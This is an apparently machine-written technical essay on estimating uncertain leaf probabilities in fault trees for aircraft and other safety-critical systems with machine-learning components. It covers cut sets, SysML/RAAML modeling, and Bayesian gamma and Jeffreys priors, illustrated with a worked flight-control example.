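# Estimating Uncertain Failure Probabilities in Fault Trees for Safety-Critical Systems with Machine-Learning Components: Bayesian and Interval Methods

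## How a fault tree turns leaf probabilities into a system risk

Fault tree analysis is a method for estimating how likely an engineered system is to fail in a serious way. The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, such as loss of control of an aircraft, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst then calculates the probability of the outcome from the probabilities of those smaller failures. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for potential faults in a missile launch control system. Smith and Allensworth (2019), in *Quantifying System Resilience Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment Techniques*, describe its spread from aerospace to the nuclear power industry by the late 1970s.

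The arithmetic is simple and undisputed, but for many parts of a new system no one has good probabilities for the leaves of the tree. Bayesian methods express what the analyst knows about an uncertain failure rate as a probability distribution, and revise that distribution as test results arrive. Interval methods use only a lower and an upper bound. The need for both has become more pressing now that designers are putting machine-learning models into safety-critical systems, because a newly trained model has no service record like that of a valve or a relay.

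### Gates, leaves and minimal cut sets

The top event of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome. The leaves at the bottom, often called basic events in the literature, are failures that the analyst assigns a probability directly instead of breaking down further. Gates connect the leaves to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. A backup system is modeled with an AND gate because both the main unit and its backup must fail for the function to be lost. Parts that must all work appear under an OR gate.

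If the inputs to a gate are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, two formulas are enough:

$$P_{\text{AND}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The output of an OR gate does not occur only when none of its inputs occur, so the second formula multiplies the probabilities that each input does not occur and subtracts the product from one. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, illustrate both formulas with a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, where the car fails if either its engine or its battery does. If the two car parts have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the phone fails with probability 0.8, the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

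An analyst can work up a whole tree this way, gate by gate, as long as the inputs to every gate are independent. If a single cause can make several leaves fail together, those leaves are not independent, and the analyst needs a different calculation.

The probability of the top event can also be computed from minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of leaves that together cause the top event, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. Jahanian describes a standard procedure for finding these sets, which starts with the top gate and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together on one row of a table, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only leaves remain, the procedure deletes any row that contains all the leaves of another row. The remaining rows are the minimal cut sets.

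Jahanian's example is a protective system with two paths for detecting a hazard and two valves for containing it. Its fault tree has seven leaves and seven minimal cut sets. If the leaves are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its leaf probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets gives an upper bound on the probability of the top event, known as the rare-event approximation. The bound is close when every probability is small. In this system the top event has a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the joint failure of the two valves accounts for about 95% of it, so improving the sensors would barely reduce the risk.

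A leaf probability is usually calculated from a failure rate. If a component fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or approximately λt when λt is small. For failures that stay hidden until an inspection, the probability depends as much on the time between inspections as on the rate. Jahanian gives each valve a rate of 1.5 failures per million hours and one test a year. The probability that a valve is out of order, averaged over the year, is then 0.0066, roughly half the product of the rate and the test interval.

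### The flight-control example

One small tree will serve as the running example. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML*, drew it up at George Mason University to show how fault trees can live inside SysML, a language for describing the parts and functions of a system. The aircraft has two flight controllers, a primary and a backup, and a monitoring and arbitration module that watches over them. Actuators move the control surfaces. The top event is loss of flight control, and it occurs if

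- the actuation of the control surfaces fails, or
- the monitoring and arbitration module fails, or
- the primary and the backup controller both fail.

The tree has four leaves, then, and three minimal cut sets, two of which contain a single leaf.

Sherry and colleagues supply four test records for the tree. They explicitly assign one, 1 failure in 1,000 hours, to the primary controller. The worked example assumes that the other three belong to the remaining leaves in the order the slides list them. It also treats every record as failures per hour of operation, because all the probabilities in a tree must use the same unit. Dividing failures by hours gives each leaf a point estimate, a single number that stands in for the unknown probability.

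| Leaf | Failures | Hours | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation of control surfaces | 27 | 9,000 | 0.0030 |
| Monitoring and arbitration module | 3 | 200 | 0.0150 |
| Backup controller | 1 | 57 | 0.0175 |
| Primary controller | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |

Working upwards, the AND gate comes first. Both controllers fail in the same hour with probability 0.0175 × 0.0010, or about 0.0000175. The two OR gates then combine this with the remaining leaves:

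$$P_{\text{top}} = 1 - (1 - 0.003)(1 - 0.015)(1 - 0.0000175) \approx 0.0180$$

To more places the result is 0.01797, and the rare-event sum gives 0.01802, so the shortcut costs almost nothing here. The monitoring module supplies about 83% of the total and actuation nearly all the rest. The pair of controllers contributes a tenth of a percent. (The assumed pairing of records and leaves does matter somewhat. Exchanging the monitoring and backup records would raise the top event to 0.0205.)

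Whether 0.018 is acceptable depends on a quantitative safety objective. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines this as an acceptable upper limit on the average probability of an event with adverse safety effects. The limit is lower for more severe effects. For large airliners, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻³ for a minor failure condition, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic condition means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

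The last of these figures dates back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed under it, with qualitative methods alongside, have proved acceptably safe in service.

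A limit that low also explains why analysts use fault trees. At that rate, one failure is expected in 10⁹ flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Nobody can measure such a low rate directly, but pumps and sensors fail often enough for their failures to be counted. Smith and Allensworth therefore advise breaking an event down to a level where data exist.

Loss of flight control would normally count as catastrophic, so the example's failure probability, which is based on numbers chosen for teaching, exceeds the objective by a factor of about eighteen million. The design would also fail regardless of the numbers, because the FAA guidance requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, and in this tree either of two single failures does.

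### What a point estimate hides

The figure 0.0180 does not show whether the test records behind it are long or short. It combines two kinds of uncertainty. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, define aleatory uncertainty as randomness in a system's behaviour that persists even under complete information. Their example is the difference in lifetime between components of the same type. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing or imprecise knowledge, and better data can reduce it. Their examples of this kind include the unknown failure rate of a new technology.

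A fault tree involves both aleatory uncertainty about whether a component will fail and epistemic uncertainty about the probability that it will. Suppose we knew that the primary controller fails at a rate of exactly 0.001 per hour. Whether it fails on tomorrow's flight would still be a matter of chance, and no amount of testing would change that. This uncertainty is aleatory, and the leaf probability describes it completely. In practice nobody knows the exact rate, which might be 0.0005 or 0.003. This uncertainty about the leaf probability is epistemic, and a point estimate leaves it out.

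How much is discarded depends on why a leaf lacks a sound probability. Sherry and colleagues list three reasons, and each leads to a different kind of error.

**Too few failures.** The primary controller ran for 1,000 hours and failed once, which gives a rate of 0.001 per hour. Sherry and colleagues ask what would happen if the engineers repeated the test, and they show ten runs of 1,000 hours with 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 2 and 1 failures. Only four of the ten reproduce the original count. This is what theory predicts. If the true rate is 0.001, the expected number of failures in 1,000 hours is one, and the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare random events, gives

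$$P(\text{exactly 1 failure}) = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

So 63% of such tests will show some other number, and an engineer who runs only one will probably record the wrong rate. More than half of the misleading tests show no failures, which makes the point estimate zero. In the flight-control tree, a zero for the primary controller would make the probability of the whole AND branch zero, as if two controllers could never fail together.

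Inferring the failure rate from a test result is just as uncertain. A single failure does little to distinguish a controller with three times the true rate from one with a fifth of it, because the first would show exactly one failure in 15% of tests and the second in 16%.

For the primary controller, this hardly affects the top event because the controller has a backup. The monitoring module has none. If its true probability of failure were 0.015, a new 200-hour test would show at most one failure about one time in five, and five or more almost as often. One failure would give a top-event estimate of 0.008, and five would give 0.028. This threefold difference would come entirely from chance in a short test, not from any change in the system. A posterior distribution represents this uncertainty by assigning probability to each of the failure rates that remain plausible given the data.

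When a new component resembles one already in service, analysts often reuse the old failure rate. The older record may be very long, which can make the rate seem more certain than it is. Smith and Allensworth point out that historical data have predictive value only to the extent that the conditions that produced them still apply. The FAA accepts experience with similar systems, provided that the applicant makes due allowance for differences in design, duty cycle and environment. Ten million hours on the previous model reduce the statistical error in its failure rate to almost nothing, but they don't establish whether the new model behaves like the previous one or how large the allowance should be.

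Early in a design, a leaf may have no failure data because it stands for a function that no one has yet built. Sherry and colleagues report that subject-matter experts then commonly give a range instead of a single number. Dang and colleagues cite disagreement among experts and the lack of reliable data as reasons why exact leaf probabilities are often unrealistic. For new or novel systems without adequate data, the FAA suggests building extra conservatism into the analysis and relaxing it once service experience is available.

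Kutej and Rass also distinguish ignorance, where relevant outcomes or mechanisms are themselves unknown, so neither a distribution nor a plausible range makes sense. In a fault tree, this is a failure that nobody thought to include. It has no leaf, and no method for handling leaf probabilities can add one.

Practitioners already know this. The FAA guidance states that component failure rates are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates of failure-condition probabilities, and asks applicants to account for the uncertainty conservatively. *Eucalyptus* (2025) presents a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory code that adds uncertainty quantification to fault trees for systems that analysts only partly understand. Yet the standard calculation, as Sherry and colleagues describe it, still uses a single number for each leaf and produces a single number for the top event.

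Learned components make the problem worse. A learned component is the hardware and software that run a trained machine-learning model, together with the processing before and after it. According to Pai, engineers of conventional aircraft have applied quantitative safety objectives only to hardware. For software they rely on a rigorous development process, and recommended practice keeps software errors out of the fault tree, so there is no long record of software failure rates to draw on. Pai departs from that practice by giving a learned detector of runway signs its own leaf, which represents insufficient performance rather than the random breakdown that a hardware leaf would represent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) similarly holds that a safety analysis must find functional insufficiencies as well as faults. Functional insufficiencies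 are performance limits that cause harm although nothing has broken. How often such a limit causes trouble depends on the conditions the component encounters in use. Test results from one airport may be a poor guide to performance at another, and after retraining, the component's own earlier results are those of an older design. If the monitoring module in the example were a learned component, all these doubts would apply to the leaf that supplies 83% of the risk.

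## Building the fault tree into the system model

Safety analysts have traditionally kept fault trees separate from the engineers' description of the system. Berres, Armonas and colleagues (2021), in *OMG RAAML standard for model-based Fault Tree Analysis*, depict this "classic" arrangement as two groups who exchange documents and talk to each other, while information about the same system is stored in several places. Sherry and colleagues identify three problems: analysts work on old designs, they introduce errors when they interpret someone else's design, and engineers cannot use the tree to choose between designs.

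Lai et al. (2021), in *Integrating Safety Analysis into Model Based Systems Engineering for Aircraft Systems*, also complain that safety work is done on obsolete designs. They argue that a common model prevents this because the analysis runs on the current version. Keeping a separate tree up to date is manageable for a system of four parts, but Clegg, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *A SysML Profile for Fault Trees* that the fault logic of a system at Rolls-Royce can fill hundreds of pages. If a designer merges two communication links, someone has to find every leaf written on the assumption that there were two.

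The common model is a system model, a structured digital description of a system's parts, functions and connections. Four kinds of SysML diagram matter here:

- A block definition diagram lists the parts, called blocks, and what each consists of.
- An internal block diagram shows how the parts connect.
- An activity diagram shows the steps by which the system carries out a function.
- A parametric diagram ties numerical properties together with equations.

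### The George Mason implementation

Matthew Amissah, one of the four George Mason authors, wrote a reusable fault tree pattern in SysML. The pattern is a template with leaves, intermediate nodes and a top-level node, so analysts don't have to invent a way to represent trees for each project.

A parametric diagram contains the gate equations, and the flight-control tree needs three. The OR gate at the top combines an actuation failure of probability *a* with a flight-control failure of probability *f*, so its output probability is *a* + *f* − *af*. This is the earlier OR formula expanded for two inputs.

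An instance table turns the template into a particular tree. In SysML, an instance is a specific case of a general definition, as one aircraft is of its type. The table lists the nodes of the flight-control tree and holds a probability for each leaf, which the equations use to calculate the probabilities of the higher nodes. Sherry and colleagues treat this table as the fault tree itself, and the familiar drawing as one way of displaying it.

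The table and the block definition diagram are linked, so an edit to either one appears in the other. This removes much of the problem of outdated designs, but only for changes that the model represents. If a supplier substitutes a less reliable controller and the block keeps its name, the leaf keeps its old value until somebody corrects it.

Finally, the paper extends the pattern so that a leaf probability is a random variable with a gamma distribution instead of a fixed number. The model then returns a distribution for the top event, including its 95th percentile. SysML can therefore represent uncertain leaves. It is less clear whether the approach works on an industrial scale, since the demonstration has four leaves and the paper lists case studies and pilot projects as future work.

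### RAAML and the York profile

Companies that exchange models need a shared vocabulary for them. For safety work, the Object Management Group (OMG), the industry consortium that publishes SysML, provides the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML). RAAML is a profile, a package of additions to SysML, with libraries of ready-made elements. According to OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026), version 1.0 became formal in April 2023, version 1.1 in December 2025, and a beta of version 1.2 followed in September 2026. RAAML covers several methods, including fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, which works upwards from the ways each part can fail to the effects on the system.

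OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles*, version 1.0 (2021), follows the international fault tree standard IEC 61025. Besides AND and OR gates, it has gates for majority votes and for failures that must happen in a given order. It also distinguishes several kinds of leaf, including dormant events, which are hidden failures that periodic tests discover, and undeveloped events, which the analyst leaves unexamined because they matter little or information is unavailable. The RelevantTo relationship links an event to the part of the design it concerns. If the event is that an insulin pump cannot be charged, the relationship would link it to the main battery.

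RAAML's general library does not assign a data type to an event's likelihood, so that the developers of each method can choose how to characterize it. The fault tree library defines it as a single real number between 0 and 1, so an undeveloped event with no information about it gets the same kind of entry as the failure of a valve with decades of records. To record this difference, a modeler has to extend the library, much as the George Mason group extended its own pattern.

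OMG describes its reference calculations for the gates as simplistic because they assume that a gate's inputs are independent. The gate for ordered failures uses the plain AND formula, which ignores order. Phil Williams, of the firm Engineer for Safety, objected to these calculations in 2021. His complaint appears in the issue list of the task force that revised the standard, OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) 1.1 RTF*. He wrote that probability is arguably the least important attribute of a fault tree, especially early on, when nobody yet knows the leaf values. He considered minimal cut sets far more valuable, and called results that ignore the dependence between real failures "misleading at best".

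The task force closed the issue without a change, replying that RAAML provides the data structures from which a tool can calculate cut sets and that vendors are responsible for the algorithms. That is a fair answer about cut sets, but it does not address the complaint about dependence. A vendor who adopts the reference equations unchanged will get the wrong result whenever one cause can disable two leaves.

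Pepper, Arifin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Risk Analysis*, apply RAAML to a car's brakes. The top event is that the driver crashes the vehicle, and one of the leaves is a cracked master cylinder. With only hydraulic and emergency brakes, the tree failed its probability requirement. The engineers added downshifting as another way to slow the car, and the tree then met the requirement. They carried the change back into the design diagrams. Such trade-offs are difficult when the fault tree is separate from the system model. But the leaf values were defaults that a user had typed in, so the example demonstrates the workflow and provides little evidence about whether such a car would be safe enough.

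Clegg and his colleagues at the University of York and Rolls-Royce built their own profile for the company's UltraFan engine demonstrator before RAAML was finished. Its main feature is two kinds of link, one from a leaf to the hardware component that fails and one from a failure mode higher in the tree to a function in an activity diagram. For example, the failure mode "Channel A LP overspeed protection ineffective" is linked to the activity that checks whether the engine's low-pressure shaft is turning too fast. An engineer who changes that activity can see which part of the fault logic depends on it.

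The York profile also keeps failure rates out of the system model, unlike the early OMG proposal. Each leaf holds only a code that identifies an entry in an external summary database. This database has more than 3,000 rows and draws on another with more than 25,000, where the company maintains its latest rates. Clegg and colleagues say that copying all this into SysML would make it harder to maintain and check. Scripts instead export the fault logic, combine it with the rates and pass the result to the company's existing analysis software. A profile of this kind could attach uncertainty to leaves without any change to SysML, as long as the database stored failure counts and test hours as well as rates.

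### Deriving the tree from the design

If the model already describes how the parts connect, software might be able to draw the fault tree from it. One advance that Sherry and colleagues want is deriving the tree from block and activity diagrams, and they point to a method that Mhenni, Nguyen and Choley published in 2014. The basic idea is to start at the output whose loss is the top event and work backwards along the connections. A block's output is lost if the block fails or if an input it needs is lost, which gives an OR gate. If either of two inputs is enough, the block is deprived of input only when both are lost, which gives an AND gate. The search stops at blocks with no inputs, and the failures of the blocks become the leaves.

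In the flight-control example, the design includes sensors that supply the controllers, but the hand-drawn tree with four leaves omits them. A program that traced the connections back from the actuators would add the sensors and show whether both controllers depend on the same one.

The diagrams also don't show how failures spread. A connection shows that a controller sends commands to an actuator, but not what the actuator does when the command is late, frozen or wrong. Most derivation methods therefore need engineers to add rules for this to the model by hand, which takes much of the effort that automation was supposed to save. *Binding Fault Logic to System Design*, a follow-up by Clegg, Stamp and McDermid of the York group, builds this information into the model by passing deviations from a function's intended behavior between blocks through their ports.

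Activity diagrams are a weaker starting point. The York group first tried an approach from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that captures fault logic in these diagrams, but it had no AND gate, which Rolls-Royce needs to represent the two redundant channels of its engine controller. Engineers also use some symbols in different ways, and the join node, where parallel paths meet, is ambiguous enough to make automatic translation difficult. According to Clegg and colleagues, the deeper problem is that systems engineers model how a system works, while safety analysts model how it fails. Fault trees often include physical or external causes outside the functional specification, which can't be extracted from a diagram that omits them.

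Deriving a fault tree from the system model also removes an independent check on the design. When an analyst draws the tree separately, a disagreement between tree and design may expose a mistake in either. A derived tree always agrees with the design. If the engineers forget that two controllers share a power supply, the tree will show the controllers as independent, and no consistency check will find the error. Clegg and colleagues accept that this loss of independent assurance needs justification and that nobody has proved that a single shared model makes systems safer. A reasonable compromise would be to derive the routine parts of the tree and have someone else look for failures that the model leaves out.

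### When a backup makes the system worse

The running example shows what engineers gain from a connected model. The monitoring module's point estimate, 0.015 per hour, is fifteen times that of the primary controller. Suppose an engineer deletes the backup and the monitoring module from the block diagram. The tree then has only two leaves, actuation and the primary controller, under a single OR gate:

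$$P_{\text{single}} = 1 - (1 - 0.003)(1 - 0.001) \approx 0.0040$$

| Design | Probability of losing control, per hour |
|---|---|
| Primary, backup and monitoring module | 0.0180 |
| Primary controller alone | 0.0040 |
| Primary, backup and a monitoring module that never fails | 0.0030 |

The redundant design is four and a half times as likely to lose control as the simple one. The backup reduces the probability of controller failure from 0.001 to 0.0000175, but it comes with a module that adds 0.015 to the probability of losing control.

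How good would the module have to be? If *p*, *b* and *m* are the failure probabilities of the primary controller, the backup and the monitoring module, redundancy helps only when

$$m < \frac{p\,(1 - b)}{1 - p\,b}$$

With the example's numbers, the limit is 0.00098, so the module would have to fail about fifteen times less often than its test record suggests. A better backup would hardly relax this limit. Even with a perfect backup (*b* = 0), the module must fail less often than the primary controller it monitors. Sherry and colleagues show the same crossover in a chart that varies the ratio of the two failure probabilities from 0.01 to 100. They conclude that the monitoring module becomes a liability above a threshold.

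Bad luck is unlikely to explain the ranking, even though the module's record is only 200 hours long. If the module's true failure rate were at the limit of 0.00098, a test of that length would produce three or more failures about once in 900 tries. The ranking is therefore much more certain than the estimate of 0.015, provided that the primary controller's rate is about right. A comparison between designs can still be correct when errors in the leaves make the absolute figure useless, and actuation, which both designs share, affects them almost equally.

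A connected model lets engineers see the fault tree update while they are still deciding whether to include the monitoring module. The calculation itself takes a few minutes on paper, and the model makes it no more accurate. The tree also shows that controllers aren't the main problem in the simple design. Even a flawless monitoring module would reduce the risk only from 0.0040 to 0.0030, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from actuation.

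### Writing uncertainty into the model

A distribution on a leaf shows how uncertain its value is, but not why, or whether the uncertainty can be reduced. A separate OMG standard, Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM), covers these questions. SysML v2 can be written as text and has more exact semantics than the first version, but it has no elements of its own for recording this information. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) adds PSUM's concepts to the language.

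PSUM starts from a belief statement, which is something a particular person or group holds to be true of the system. The modeler attaches uncertainties to the statement and classifies each one as aleatory or epistemic, as fully, partly or not at all reducible, and as subjective (based on judgment) or objective (based on evidence). Separate elements record the uncertainty's source, such as missing information or a measurement that is too coarse, and its effect. The effect may itself be uncertain, so a modeler can trace a chain of consequences through the design.

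One of the examples is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car's decision software waits for a signal from its sensors, but something may block the radar. The extended model has one transition for when the signal arrives and another for when it doesn't. It marks both as epistemic and partly reducible, because more sensors would help but an obstruction could block them all. The second transition also carries a high-impact collision risk, but neither transition has a probability.

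The evaluation covered seven publicly available models with 3,685 lines in total. Zhang and colleagues marked 115 uncertain elements in them: 76 transitions between states, 29 messages, 9 actions and only one numerical attribute. That attribute was the diameter of a car's wheel, specified as 33 inches with a tolerance of 1.5%. Almost half of the 115 elements came from a model of a mining ship in an online game.

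These results show that the notation can express many kinds of uncertainty across different models, but they show much less about calculation. A leaf probability is a numerical attribute, and the results include only one example from that category. The paper says that the extension "potentially" enables analysis of how uncertainty propagates, and that this still needs empirical evidence.

The annotations may be more useful for a tree's structure than for its numbers. In the mining-ship model, the authors added a transition for a failure to engage the ship's defenses. It occurs if the control port, the shield, the drone bay or the turret is not operational, which is an OR gate with four leaves. Marking a behavior as uncertain led them to write down fault logic that the original model lacked and which automatic derivation requires. Joining the two lines of work will take some effort because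 RAAML 1.0 builds on SysML v1. In 2025, Pepper and colleagues still listed RAAML's integration with SysML v2 as future work.

### Leaves for functional insufficiencies

Functional insufficiencies, such as a neural network's tendency to overlook pedestrians, need their own leaves in the fault tree. Marc Zeller of Siemens includes them by extending the component fault tree, in which every component has its own small tree. Failures enter and leave this tree through the component's ports, and software joins the small trees into a large one by following the connections in the system design. Different experts can then write the trees for different components, and other projects can reuse them.

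Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* calls the extended version a component fault and deficiency tree. Its leaves can be deficiencies as well as ordinary failures. A deficiency combines a functional insufficiency with the conditions that trigger it. For a pedestrian detector, the insufficiency might be poor performance on dark clothing, and the trigger might be a badly lit street. Both kinds of leaf lead into the same gates, so a single minimal cut set can contain both a broken distance sensor and a weakness of the network.

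The case study was a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and the YOLO neural network, and combines the two sources. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller's team built one fault tree element in the rover's system model for each component, from actuator to sensor, and then used the minimal cut sets to find where safeguards were missing.

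That analysis was purely qualitative. In 2023 Zeller reported that no approach to quantifying deficiencies was available yet, and suggested Bayesian networks as a possible route. He also questioned whether one leaf should always combine an insufficiency with its trigger, since modeling them separately suits some cases better. Separate leaves would also help with estimating probabilities. How often a rover meets badly lit streets depends on where it operates, whereas how often the network fails on them depends on its training. Moving the rover to another site changes the first frequency but may not change the second. The calculation would have to multiply the frequency of badly lit streets by the conditional probability of an error on them, not by the network's overall error rate, because errors concentrate there.

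### When the tree itself is uncertain

A tree can also be wrong about which parts the system has. This happens early in a design, before the engineers have settled on the redundancy, and when analysts study a system from outside. *Eucalyptus* addresses this by giving each part a probability of existence. For example, an analyst who has seen a photograph of an aircraft may be certain that it has a propeller and nearly certain that it has a battery, but give a second battery a 50% chance and a third 25%.

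The code uses a Monte Carlo method to draw many possible trees at random from these probabilities, and checks whether a given set of failures causes the top event in each one. In the simplest test, one component has already failed and a backup exists with probability 0.5. The system is therefore down in half of all cases, and the sampled result approaches 0.5 as the number of trees grows.

The larger example has 21 leaves, of which 12 certainly exist and 9 are possible redundancies. The developers first assumed that every part exists and checked every combination of up to five failures.

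| Failed leaves | Combinations | Combinations that cause the top event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 210 | 46 | 21.9% |
| 3 | 1,330 | 485 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 5,985 | 3,113 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 20,349 | 13,615 | 66.9% |

Each share is the chance of a top event if exactly that many leaves fail and every combination is equally likely, so the shares measure robustness rather than the system's failure probability. The first two rows also show part of the tree's structure. Two leaves can each cause the top event alone. At least one of them appears in 39 pairs, so the other 7 failing pairs must be minimal cut sets.

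For the uncertain version, the developers drew 1,000 trees for each number of failures and tested 10,000 random failure scenarios in every tree. They then repeated the calculation with one component at a time certain to exist. The difference from the baseline measures how much learning that the component exists would change the result. It can be positive or negative, because an additional part may be a backup or another thing that can fail, as the monitoring module was. Sampling wasn't strictly necessary here, because nine uncertain parts allow only 512 different trees. Checking all of them against all 20,349 combinations of five failures would take about as many evaluations as the ten million the developers used for each case. Enumeration quickly becomes impossible for systems with dozens of uncertain parts.

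The existence probabilities are judgments, and the template must already contain every part that might exist. Averaging over trees can also hide how much the risk depends on the design. If an outside analyst gave the flight-control system an even chance of having the backup and the monitoring module together, the average probability of losing control would be about 0.011 per hour. Neither design has that risk, since one gives 0.018 and the other 0.004. Reporting the two results separately, with the chance of each, shows that finding out which design the aircraft has would remove most of the uncertainty about its risk.

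## Estimating a leaf from few or no observed failures

Bayesian updating can be used to estimate how often a part fails. The analyst starts with a prior, which expresses what is known about the failure rate before the test, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record at each possible rate. The product, rescaled to integrate to one, is the posterior.

### Updating a failure rate

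If a component fails at a constant rate λ, the number of failures *k* in *t* hours follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k \mid \lambda) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

Only the factor λᵏe^(−λt) depends on the unknown rate in a way that matters here, so it helps to choose a prior of the same form. The gamma distribution has a density proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), where *a* is the shape and *b* is a quantity in hours. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

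$$\lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda} \times \lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda t} = \lambda^{a+k-1} e^{-(b+t)\lambda}$$

which is again a gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *k* and hours *b* + *t*. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. The whole update consists of two additions, and the prior acts like an earlier test with *a* failures in *b* hours. A gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution has mean *a*/*b* and standard deviation √*a*/*b*, and its mode is (*a* − 1)/*b* if *a* is at least 1.

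For some components the natural record is a number of trials, such as commands to close a valve. The likelihood of *r* failures in *n* trials is then proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and the conjugate prior is the beta distribution:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(a, b) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; p \mid r, n \sim \text{Beta}(a + r,\; b + n - r)$$

Here the prior acts like *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*).

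Sherry and colleagues give a leaf with *k* failures in *n* trials or hours a gamma(*k* + 0.5, *n*) distribution. For trials, this approximates a beta distribution, and the approximation is close when failures are rare. With one failure in 57 trials, the gamma mean is 0.0263 and the beta mean is 0.0259.

The primary flight controller, with one failure in 1,000 hours, gets a gamma(1.5, 1,000) distribution. Its mean is 0.0015 per hour, its mode 0.0005 and its 95th percentile 0.0039. The point estimate of 0.001 is halfway between the mode and the mean, as it is under this rule for any record with at least one failure. The point estimate would be the mode, as the George Mason slides describe it, only if the rule added 1 to the failure count instead of 0.5.

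| Leaf | Posterior | Point estimate | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation | gamma(27.5, 9,000) | 0.0030 | 0.0031 | 0.0022 to 0.0041 |
| Monitoring module | gamma(3.5, 200) | 0.0150 | 0.0175 | 0.0054 to 0.035 |
| Backup controller | gamma(1.5, 57) | 0.0175 | 0.0263 | 0.0031 to 0.069 |
| Primary controller | gamma(1.5, 1,000) | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 to 0.0039 |

The upper end of the range is about twice the lower end for actuation and 22 times the lower end for each controller. This ratio is the same for both controllers because each failed once. The primary controller's longer test lowers both ends of its range by the same factor.

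Which number from the posterior an analyst needs depends on the question. The probability of at least one failure in the next *s* hours, averaged over everything the posterior leaves open, is

$$P(\text{failure within } s) = 1 - \left(\frac{b}{b+s}\right)^{a}$$

For a single hour, this probability is almost equal to the posterior mean, so the best figure for the primary controller's next hour is 0.0015, which is 50% higher than the point estimate. Over the next 1,000 hours, the probability is 0.65.

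This formula includes the epistemic uncertainty about the rate and the aleatory uncertainty about when a failure happens at a given rate. The second is easy to leave out by mistake. In *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations*, Paulos, Tirone and colleagues (2026) simulate a spacecraft thruster with four valves, each of which can stick open or closed. When every failure mode has a gamma(2, 100,000) distribution, the simulated thruster fails in about 6% of three-year missions, while a conventional calculation with the SAPHIRE risk code gives 67%. The team, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, attributes such gaps mainly to unrealistic assumptions in the conventional method. But the 6% matches a calculation in which each failure comes at exactly 1/λ hours, so that only the rate is random. Under that assumption, a given failure mode has an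 11% chance of occurring within three years. The formula above gives 37%, which would make the thruster fail in roughly half of all missions.

### Where the extra half failure comes from

The 0.5 in the rule is the shape parameter of the Jeffreys prior, which Paulos and colleagues describe as the typical choice for failure rates. This prior avoids an old objection to the uniform prior. An analyst who knows nothing about a failure rate λ might treat all its values as equally likely, but could just as well treat all values of 1/λ, the mean time between failures, as equally likely. A prior that is uniform in λ is not uniform in 1/λ, so the two choices lead to different posteriors from the same data.

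Harold Jeffreys's solution was a recipe that gives equivalent answers on every scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish a parameter value from its neighbors. For the Poisson distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood is *k* ln λ − λ*t* plus a constant, and its second derivative is −*k*/λ². The expected count is λ*t*, so the information is

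$$I(\lambda) = \frac{E[k]}{\lambda^2} = \frac{t}{\lambda} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

That density is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and zero hours. It treats all values of √λ as equally likely. It is improper, because the area under it is infinite, but any positive test time produces a proper posterior. For pass-or-fail trials, the same method gives a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

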